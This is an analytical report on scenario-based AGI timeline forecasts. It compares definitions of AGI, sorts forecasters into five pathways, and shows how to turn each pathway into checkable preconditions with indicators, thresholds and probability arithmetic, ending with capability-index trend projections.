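# Scenario-based AGI timeline forecasts and how to judge their preconditions

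## Timeline scenarios and the five pathways

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A timeline forecast estimates when the first such system will exist. Company executives, machine-learning researchers and professional forecasters publish these estimates, which in late 2026 differ by decades. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median of 2050. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that the panel used a written definition of AGI and the report gives none, so nobody can say in advance what would make the report's prediction right.

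AGI forecasts differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently. The rest of the difference comes from disagreement about how AI will progress, which a forecast doesn't show if it gives only a year.

### What a scenario adds to a date

The simplest forecast is a year or a short range of years. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, down from three to five (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). A distribution attaches probabilities to dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from its author's earlier estimate of about 15%.

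A scenario also states the conditions under which the date would be right. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, by the think tank Convergence Analysis, describes seven scenarios in which transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives by 2035. In "Straight Path", developers reach it just by training larger models with more computing power. In "New Spark", this scaling hits a serious bottleneck, and AI systems that do AI research then restore the earlier pace of progress. Suppose scaling stalls in 2028. Someone who believed in 2035 because of Straight Path should now expect a later date, while someone who believed in it because of New Spark already expected a stall and should look at how well AI does research.

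Stating a forecast's conditions also makes it possible to see which parts of it were right. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 because four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training on large bodies of text, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and software that lets models act as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that all four drivers had held up so far, but that the capabilities he had projected for the end of 2026 were too low. That is a reason to keep his account of what drives progress and project faster gains, which is much more than he could have learned from a missed year alone.

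The same method can be used to judge other people's forecasts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what would need to happen before then for the prediction to be likely, considers that course of events improbable, and estimates the chance that the prediction comes true at around 6%.

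However, adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid progress toward superhuman AI, described this trade-off in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026). He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specifics is worthwhile even when the particular story is unlikely. A story with five independent conditions, each 80% likely, has about a one-in-three chance of coming true as written (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A vivid scenario can therefore feel more probable than a vague one while being less so, and it makes sense to keep the list of preconditions short when estimating probabilities.

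Distributions also depend on conditions, often unstated ones. In its August 2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, acknowledged that it had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. It then made every forecast conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates are early for anyone who expects regulation to slow progress.

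### What counts as AGI

Four definitions turn up most often, and they set quite different bars.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which work counts or how much is "most", so people can disagree about whether a system meets the definition. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra was among those who disagreed. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) called the debate unproductive and proposed a milestone that would be harder to argue about, namely a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. People again claimed that AGI had arrived in September 2026.

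Surveys of researchers tend to use the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked them to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. "Every task" includes physical work, and "more cheaply" excludes a system that does the work better but costs more than human workers.

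*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines HLMI as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. This definition is older and much easier to meet than the one Grace's survey respondents were given, yet the report cites dates from that survey. Language models did most of the drafting, and the report's authors directed and checked the work. The report is a good overview of the debate, but it is safer to check any particular figure, and the wording behind it, in the original source.

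The AI Futures Project's target is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI requires more skill than OpenAI's phrase does, but it excludes manual work, which HLMI includes. A model with no robot body could therefore reach TED-AI and still fall well short of HLMI.

The last definition comes from psychology. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, and adapt tests designed for people to produce a score from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst deficits. In any single domain, an educated adult is a lower bar than a top expert, but the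 system has to clear it in every domain. A model could therefore do most paid desk work better than people and still fail on memory alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the systems tested in 2025 fail because their abilities are uneven, very strong on knowledge but weak on some basic cognitive abilities.

The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. In Grace's survey, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while a separately worded question about the full automation of labour produced 2116, 69 years later. Many readers would take the two questions as equivalent, though each was put to a different group of the surveyed researchers. For short timelines, the effect is smaller in years but just as large in proportion. Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition "can easily double or triple"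 a forecast that is a few years out.

Cotra addresses the problem with a series of milestones based on what would happen without the humans. In AI research, *adequacy* is the point at which AI systems can just barely keep the field moving without human help. *Parity* comes when losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing all the people would. At *supremacy*, research would go faster without people, much as a chess program gains nothing from a human partner. In 2026 she expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Any of the three could be described as "AI has automated AI research", but her expected dates for them span about half a decade.

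The pathways below use the loose definition of AGI from the opening sentence, which is AI that can do most cognitive work at the level of skilled people. Where a forecaster uses a different definition, it appears next to the date.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters who use the same definition of AGI can still be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three. The first is the creation of the capability, probably inside the company that built it and possibly before outsiders know. The second is deployment, when firms and agencies build the system into products and everyday work. The third is the start of social transformation, when the effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

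Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the third. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

The gap between the events could be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed adoption by two to four decades. The gap could also be shorter this time. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, software doesn't require rewiring a factory, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own introduction. Sarma and colleagues keep the three stages but don't assume that the historical delays will repeat, which seems right. Sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply an organisation has changed its work, but nobody has yet observed a technology that can do part of the reorganising.

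The distinction also affects how to read evidence. OpenAI's GDPval is a benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs, and GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after its release. Yet AI's economic effects were still muted when *How close is AI to taking my job*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, discussed the result in 2026. AI may already have the capability, with deployment lagging behind. Epoch AI leans towards a different explanation, that the benchmark misses much of what real jobs involve and so AI doesn't have the capability yet. The first explanation supports an early date for AGI and a late one for its effects, while the second supports later dates for both.

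All date bands in what follows refer to the first event, the existence of the capability.

### The five pathways

This report sorts AGI forecasts into five pathways. The labels and date bands are its own working scheme, as no published standard defines these pathways, and others could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. Each pathway includes a claim about when or how AGI arrives and its preconditions, which are the things that must be true for AGI to arrive as claimed.

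Matching forecasters to pathways takes care because few of them forecast exactly the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, belongs with the accelerated view, but the mid-2028 median in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is for a milestone before AGI. That milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast on the platform Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, for a bar lower than most definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AI that is better than top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. That is a demanding bar, and the panel's median would presumably be earlier for an easier one.

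Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, fits the conservative pathway more for his reasons than his timing. He argues that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan, which is the pathway's central claim. But in 2024 he also said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. If a new line of research succeeds quickly, the conservative precondition comes true at a central date. The "or" in the conservative row covers this case.

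| Pathway | Claim | Working date band | Main preconditions | Who holds a view near it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuous | Capability jumps far above its earlier trend | Any | AI research feeds back on itself very quickly, or a new method brings a large gain at once | Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose "FOOM" scenario has one project rapidly outpace the world (Sarma and colleagues) |
| Accelerated | AGI arrives soon because AI speeds up its own development | Before 2030 | AI takes over much of AI research; computing power keeps growing; nobody slows development on purpose | Demis Hassabis (Hunt); Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) |
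| Central | Present trends carry on and are enough | The 2030s | Computing power and algorithms keep improving; reliability and autonomy catch up with raw skill | Metaculus, about 2033 for an easier bar (Sarma and colleagues); Ajeya Cotra, self-sufficient AI plausible within 5–10 years (Cotra) |
| Extended | Present methods work in the end, but more slowly | The 2040s | Shortages of data, power, chips or money, or deliberate restrictions, hold progress back for years | The median of surveyed AI researchers, 2047 for HLMI (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) |
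| Conservative | Present methods stall short of AGI | 2050 or later, or only after a new line of research | Something essential is missing, such as lasting learning from experience or a model of the physical world | Gary Marcus and, for his reasons, Yann LeCun (Sarma and colleagues); by date, the expert panel's 2050 (Lee) |

The survey and panel entries give only dates. A researcher who answered 2047 may expect slow, steady progress or a breakthrough in 2046, and the median does not show which.

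Four of the five pathways are defined by when AGI arrives, but "discontinuous" is defined by how suddenly it arrives, so it can overlap with any of the others. A feedback loop that took AI from useful assistant to AGI within a few weeks in 2028 would be both accelerated and discontinuous. A new learning method that suddenly worked in 2055, after decades of stagnation, would be both conservative and discontinuous. If the last date band includes "never", the four bands cover every possibility, so their probabilities have to add up to 100% without the discontinuous pathway. The probability of a jump is a separate number, which may well differ from band to band.

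### Two published schemes

The RAND report sorts experts into three archetypes. *Scaling maximalists* think current architectures plus more computing power will produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *Paradigm shift advocates* think deep learning is a sound base but scaling it won't be enough. The moderates among them expect targeted innovations to produce AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while the more sceptical expect AGI to require a new paradigm and arrive in the 2050s or later. *Economic skeptics* doubt that the technology will change the economy quickly, but can hold almost any view on the technology itself.

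Three points of dispute, which the report calls cruxes, underlie the archetypes. The capability crux is whether scaling existing methods suffices. The takeoff crux is how fast AI improves once it reaches human level at key tasks, and the diffusion crux is how fast an AGI would transform the economy. The accelerated and central pathways differ from the conservative one mainly on the capability crux. The takeoff crux bears on the discontinuous pathway, though Sarma and colleagues ask about speed after human level and a jump could also come before it. None of the five pathways corresponds to the diffusion crux, because they date the arrival of the capability, so someone who doubts that AGI would quickly transform the economy could accept any of them.

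The RAND report also has a gap. It largely assumes that investment and scaling continue, and it mentions a long stagnation without examining it in detail. Much of the extended pathway falls in this gap, in scenarios where the methods work but money, electricity or political permission runs short.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank the Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and the degree to which a few developers control it. In The Plateau, training data runs short, agents lose track of long tasks and funding dries up. In Big AI, a handful of American firms own highly capable agents that still need human oversight. Diplomacy and Arms Race both assume rapid progress, but a frightening incident leads governments to cooperate in Diplomacy, while mutual suspicion leads them to start secret military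 projects in Arms Race. In Take-off, AI systems take over their own development, and a fictional company announces before the end of 2027 that it has achieved AGI, while experts disagree about whether it has.

The Plateau loosely resembles the extended and conservative pathways, and Take-off loosely resembles the accelerated one. The storylines end between 2029 and 2032, so they cannot be used to distinguish AGI in the 2040s from AGI in the 2060s. They also have no probabilities attached. According to Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the team chose them partly as thought-provoking starting points for policy.

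To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent of one another, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is a yes if AI agents can speed up the whole AI research and development process at least threefold, even if nobody uses them that way. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest into about ten types. The original 25 factors also included a discontinuous take-off, defined as a leading developer going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. The team left it out of the final nine, classing it as an upstream factor that mostly raises the chance of AI systems with the wrong goals.

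## Turning a pathway into preconditions that can be checked

The Centre for Future Generations' question about a threefold speed-up of AI research is most of the way to something a reader can check, since it has a quantity and a threshold. To judge a forecast with it, the reader still has to decide how to measure the speed-up and what a "no" would do to the forecast. Getting from a pathway to a set of usable questions takes five steps, in this order:

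1. Fix the target: what kind of system has to do what, how well, and at what cost.
2. List what must hold for the pathway to come about as described.
3. Mark each item as necessary (the pathway fails without it), sufficient (it is enough by itself) or merely helpful (it raises the odds).
4. Choose an indicator for each item, with a threshold and a date.
5. Write down, before the results come in, what would count against the item.

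### Why the target comes first

The list of preconditions depends on which kind of AGI the scenario forecasts. A system that has to do every job a person does will need cheap robotic hands, but one that only has to do office work won't need hands at all. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

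In September 2026 two of the industry's most prominent figures skipped this step. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra with the message quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Hours later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

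*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, points out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compares Astra's known results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. The scores OpenAI reported range from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench, so the verdict on whether AGI has arrived depends on which of these is used as the test.

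Some tests had no result for Astra. The comparison lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from earlier models, for Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a human. It lists the same for the Lovelace Test, which tests whether a system can create something its designers cannot account for. The Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

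The Society was also careful about which system it credited. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny when the Society wrote. A target has to refer to a single system. Otherwise people can combine the best results of several systems and announce AGI when no single system meets the target.

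One test in the comparison, from Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, comes close to a usable target. It lists ten very different tasks and counts success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. This gives it a pass mark, although the benchmark scores above don't show how many of the ten tasks Astra can do. The test also doesn't depend on any single task, which matters if the computer scientist Toby Walsh is right that "there will never be a single test" for AGI, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, but people can only debate where to set the threshold once someone has specified one.

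### What must hold and what only helps

A precondition can be necessary for a pathway without being necessary for AGI. On the accelerated pathway, AGI arrives before 2030 because AI speeds up its own development, so the pathway fails if AI does little of the research. AGI could still arrive in 2029 through scaling alone, and a forecaster who had recorded only the date would then wrongly count the accelerated pathway as correct.

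Ruling out a condition that is sufficient but not necessary does not refute a pathway. A lasting shortage of electricity might be enough to push AGI into the 2040s, and so might a shortage of chips or an international treaty. Finding that electricity is plentiful is therefore only weak evidence against the extended pathway, because any of the other causes could still produce the delay. Refuting the pathway would require ruling out every plausible cause of delay.

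Many items that look necessary are only helpful. Cheaper chips make AGI easier to build, but better algorithms could make up for expensive chips. An item like that should raise or lower the probability of another precondition (here, that developers can afford enough computation) and shouldn't be multiplied in as a separate factor.

The label also determines how much a result should change the forecast. Suppose a pathway has a 20% chance of coming true and one of its necessary preconditions has an 80% chance of holding. The pathway's chance drops to zero if the precondition fails, but rises only to 0.20/0.80 = 25% if it holds. If the precondition had a 50% chance instead, learning that it holds would double the pathway's chance to 40%. Most of the effort is therefore best spent on necessary preconditions that are seriously in doubt.

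### Indicators, thresholds and dates

The central pathway requires autonomy to catch up with raw skill, which can't be checked as stated. One possible indicator is OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by operating a computer. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes on each task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. A reader might then predict that some model will complete at least 95% of these tasks without help by the end of 2028. They could also decide in advance that a best score below 85% on that date would count against the precondition, and that anything in between would leave the matter open. The date and thresholds here are only illustrative, but a reader who commits to specific ones can turn out to be wrong.

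A precondition also needs to specify the test conditions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, ran Astra on the latest version in two different harnesses (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test). The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, which let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. A forecaster who set a 90% threshold in 2025 would probably not have thought to specify whether this was allowed, but Astra meets the threshold only in the second harness. OpenAI also revised five of its published metrics after the launch, so it helps to specify whose figures count and on what date.

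Thresholds for distant dates are harder to set. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too high to be distinguished. Test questions also leak into training data. A threshold for 2028 can use a benchmark that exists today, but one for 2040 probably can't, so it is safer to define it by a kind of work. The report defines its suggested triggers for a rethink this way, such as AI completing multiweek software projects by itself.

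### The arithmetic of joint conditions

Multiplying the probabilities of the necessary preconditions gives the chance of AGI only if the preconditions are independent and AGI cannot arrive any other way. Usually neither is true. The figure of about 33% worked out earlier, from five preconditions at 80% each, depends on both assumptions.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that investment in AI stays high. If it does, each of the five preconditions has a 95% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. The overall chance for each one is still 80% (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80). But the chance that all five hold is now about 58% (0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵), because the preconditions share a cause and so tend to hold or fail together. If they always held or failed together, the chance of all five would be 80%, which is the most it can be.

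Alternative routes raise the figure too. If each of the five independent preconditions has a substitute that works half the time, the chance of getting past each one rises from 80% to 90%, and the total from 33% to 59%. If the five have no substitutes but there is also an independent route to AGI with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one route works is 46%.

Preconditions can also be negatively correlated. The accelerated pathway requires that AI take over much of AI research and that nobody deliberately slow development. If AI does take over much of the research, governments could well respond by trying to slow development. The chance that both conditions hold is then lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

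There is a rule that covers all of these cases except the alternative routes, which is to multiply conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is always correct, but the later terms are hard to estimate because the forecaster has to imagine a world where the earlier steps have succeeded and judge the next step in that world.

It isn't obvious in which direction people usually err. In a 1974 passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, Daniel Kahneman wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance of several things all happening and underestimate the chance of at least one happening. They start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough. Writing out the steps corrects for this, but the writer also chooses how many to list. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how a long list of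 slightly underestimated steps can make almost anything look improbable, while a long list of alternative routes can make it look probable. Ten independent routes to AGI at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one works, even if all ten probabilities were guesses.

### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, used a chain of this kind to argue that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1% likely. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour. This demanding definition excludes a superhuman system that is too expensive, as well as a cheap one that does only some kinds of work well. Each probability in the chain assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

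| Step, by 2043 | Chance given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
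| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.4% |

Most of these numbers look moderate. Ten steps at 58% each would give the same 0.4%. Even odds would require an average of about 93% per step, which feels overconfident to most people who have thought about forecasting.

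Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because Trump had to pass six stages, each with a 50% chance. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky argued that people update too little when they only imagine the earlier stages succeeding, and that they forget alternative routes. They also favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages brings any total close to zero.

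Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They conceded that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but denied making the underlying mistakes. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, already assumed a world on track for AGI, where firms build factories and power plants far faster than they do now. They said their unconditional figure would be much lower. They had also kept the steps generic so that almost any route to AGI would have to pass through them. They invited readers to put in their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%.

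The method has other defenders. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates for cryonics Yudkowsky had also attacked, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that people routinely use it, with fair success, to estimate how many customers will get through each stage of a sale. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the technique all the time. So the technique itself isn't a fallacy, and a particular chain should be judged by whether it contains the errors.

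This forecast seems to commit at least two of these errors. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out that much of the 30% risk from war came from a possible conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If chip production has already expanded greatly, as an earlier step in the chain assumes, Taiwan matters far less. The forecasters had known about the conditioning problem, but Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the figure might have stayed too close to today's distribution of production.

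Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection, that the steps can make up for one another. The sum of five random quantities has a one-half chance of being above average, but the chance that each of the five is above its own average is only 1/32, or about 3%. In the same way, very efficient algorithms could make AGI possible without a massive expansion of chip production. Sanders answered that the probabilities were conditional, and Christiano replied that this doesn't help. Christiano looks right on this point, because conditioning accounts for correlation between necessary steps but doesn't correct an estimate that treats helpful steps as necessary.

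Nobody can grade the forecast yet, because seventeen of its twenty years remain, but several of its steps look different in late 2026. The 60% for algorithms now seems too low, and Sanders thought even in 2023 that higher figures were reasonable. The evidence on learning speed is mixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer interactions than people did to solve unfamiliar game-like environments. But games give immediate feedback, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were worried about skills with slow and expensive feedback, such as driving a car or teaching children to swim.

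The 16% for running costs, the lowest number in the chain, rested largely on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. One can now measure a model's cost per finished task, which is a much better indicator. OpenAI's launch figures for computer use are in minutes, though, not dollars. If a system completes 72.6% of its tasks, the hourly price should also include the wages of whoever finds and fixes the rest.

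Astra's results have little bearing on robots, since the evaluations the AGI Society lists for it cover areas such as software, science and office work. The outlook for chips and power seems somewhat better than in 2023, given what Sarma and colleagues call unprecedented capital investment in AI infrastructure. The remaining risks now have three fewer years in which to occur. If they are spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all five rises from 38% to about 45%.

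If a reader raises the first three steps to 90% each and changes nothing else, the total rises from 0.4% to 7.6%. Even that is probably too low, because if the algorithms arrive early, there is time to recover from a war or a depression, as Sanders acknowledged at the time. The forecast is also a poor argument against the accelerated and central pathways, which concern the first system that can do most cognitive work. Such a system needs no robots and could cost far more than $25 an hour.

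### Common errors

Forrester accuses critics of AI of moving the goalposts, and Marcus is its main example. Marcus helped to develop the ten-domain definition on which GPT-5 scored 57%, but answered Huang with the ten tasks instead. The charge is only partly fair, because the ten tasks existed before Astra and so weren't invented to deny that Astra was AGI. Still, anyone who keeps two standards can cite whichever one AI has yet to meet. Enthusiasts can also move the goalposts, by lowering the threshold to whatever the newest model has just reached. Sometimes a threshold should change, for example because the test turns out to contain broken questions, and then it is best to keep the old threshold on record and report the result under both.

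A second error is to choose an indicator that measures something other than the precondition. Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence, and ARC Prize said of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Training compute is fairly easy to observe, but Sarma and colleagues warn that it doesn't determine how capable a system is and that developers can game compute thresholds. One way to test an indicator is to ask whether it could reach its threshold while the precondition remained false. The OSWorld indicator could, because a model might finish 95% of short computer tasks and still lose track of a month-long project, so it needs to be paired with a second indicator.

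Some preconditions are so vague that nothing could count against them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of the launch, Marcus expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". This may well be right, but no number of successes would show it to be wrong. The conservative pathway's precondition that "something essential is missing" has the same weakness until somebody says what is missing and which test would reveal it. Putting a number on a vague claim doesn't help much. Christiano couldn't tell what the 60% for algorithms in the 2043 forecast referred to, and asked whether it allowed for unlimited computing power. Sanders explained that it meant algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. The wording of the step should have included this from the start, since a reader who assumed unlimited computing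 power would have put the figure far higher.

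## The central pathway and the trends it relies on

On the central pathway, AGI arrives in the 2030s because present trends continue and are enough to produce it. This pathway has two preconditions. First, the inputs to AI progress, mainly computing power and better algorithms, must keep growing at roughly recent rates. Second, the gains must spread from tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs, to open-ended work whose quality someone has to judge.

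The pathway requires inputs to keep growing and gains to spread across domains. If the inputs stalled, a new idea could still lead to AGI in the 2030s. If the gains don't spread, another decade of the same progress could produce systems that can prove almost any theorem but that nobody would trust to plan a research project.

### The four drivers

In pretraining, the first stage, a model reads a vast body of text, predicts what comes next at each point, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. More computation allows a larger model and more text, and performance has improved fairly regularly with each tenfold increase. Through early 2025, the computation used to train leading models grew more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms also made each unit of computation about three times as effective each year, so "effective" computation grew roughly twelvefold a year.

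Reinforcement learning then trains the model to reason. The developer sets a problem with a known answer, the model writes out a chain of reasoning, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right answer. For years this barely worked, because models almost never reached the right answer and so there was little to strengthen. By 2024 pretrained models were good enough, and that September OpenAI released the first of these "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers can also use the solutions one model got right as training data for the next.

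The third driver is computation at the time of use. A model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem a hundred times and return the most common answer, so a customer who pays enough can now get some of the capabilities that cheaper models will have later. The fourth is agent software, which gives the model tools, files and a record of its work so far, and keeps running it until the job is finished.

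These drivers depend on one another. Better pretraining means more right answers for reinforcement learning to strengthen, and more reliable reasoning makes it worth giving a model more time or a longer job. All four also draw on the same supply of chips, so a shortage of computing power would hit them all at once. (Growth in computing power has already slowed since 2023, which matters most for the extended pathway.)

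### Extending the line

A common way to project progress is to ignore the inputs and extend the trend in results. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score based on at least four benchmarks from a pool of over three dozen. The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

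Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the thirteen reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 (137) to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162). The line rises 14 points a year. A line fitted the same way to the ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the record scores by date instead and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after.

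For mid-November 2026, the trend line gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 according to that month's Epoch Brief, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. A score of 174 is about five months ahead of the trend line.

Some of the lead may come from Epoch refitting every score in the index as new models and benchmarks come in, which can move old scores by a few points. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and the November brief gives it 169. If the newer fit also raised Fable 5.2's score by three points, that score would be closer to 171 on the older scale, still above the line but well inside the interval.

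The record also rises in uneven steps. No model released between 9 June and mid-August beat Fable 5, and by then the trend line had risen two points above the record. Progress would have seemed to be slowing in August and accelerating in November, but both changes may have been ordinary scatter.

The bigger weakness is that the prediction interval accounts for noisy scores and scatter around the line, but not for a change in the line's slope, which happened in 2024. Extending the 6-point trend from February 2025 would have given about 146 for November 2026, which is 28 points too low.

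Todd made a milder version of this mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. The new pace held. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores can look stuck shortly before models solve most of a benchmark. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

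A forecaster in late 2026 has two reasons for some caution about the fast line. First, the index has risen in a straight line while the inputs have grown exponentially. If a tenfold yearly increase in effective computation produces 14 points, the same relationship would produce only about 7 from a threefold increase. Second, the recent slope may include a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, which started from very little. That stage of training probably cost only about $1 million for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Developers could afford to increase that amount a thousandfold once, but not a second time.

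Still, the central pathway could survive a considerable slowdown. Fable 5.2 scores roughly 48 points higher than GPT-4 on the index. At the present rate of 14 points a year, AI would gain another 48 points by about spring 2030. At 6 points a year, less than half that rate, it would do so by late 2034, with half of the 2030s left. The first precondition is therefore looser than it sounds. However, the index can't be used to tell whether 48 more points would amount to AGI, because no score on it corresponds to AGI.

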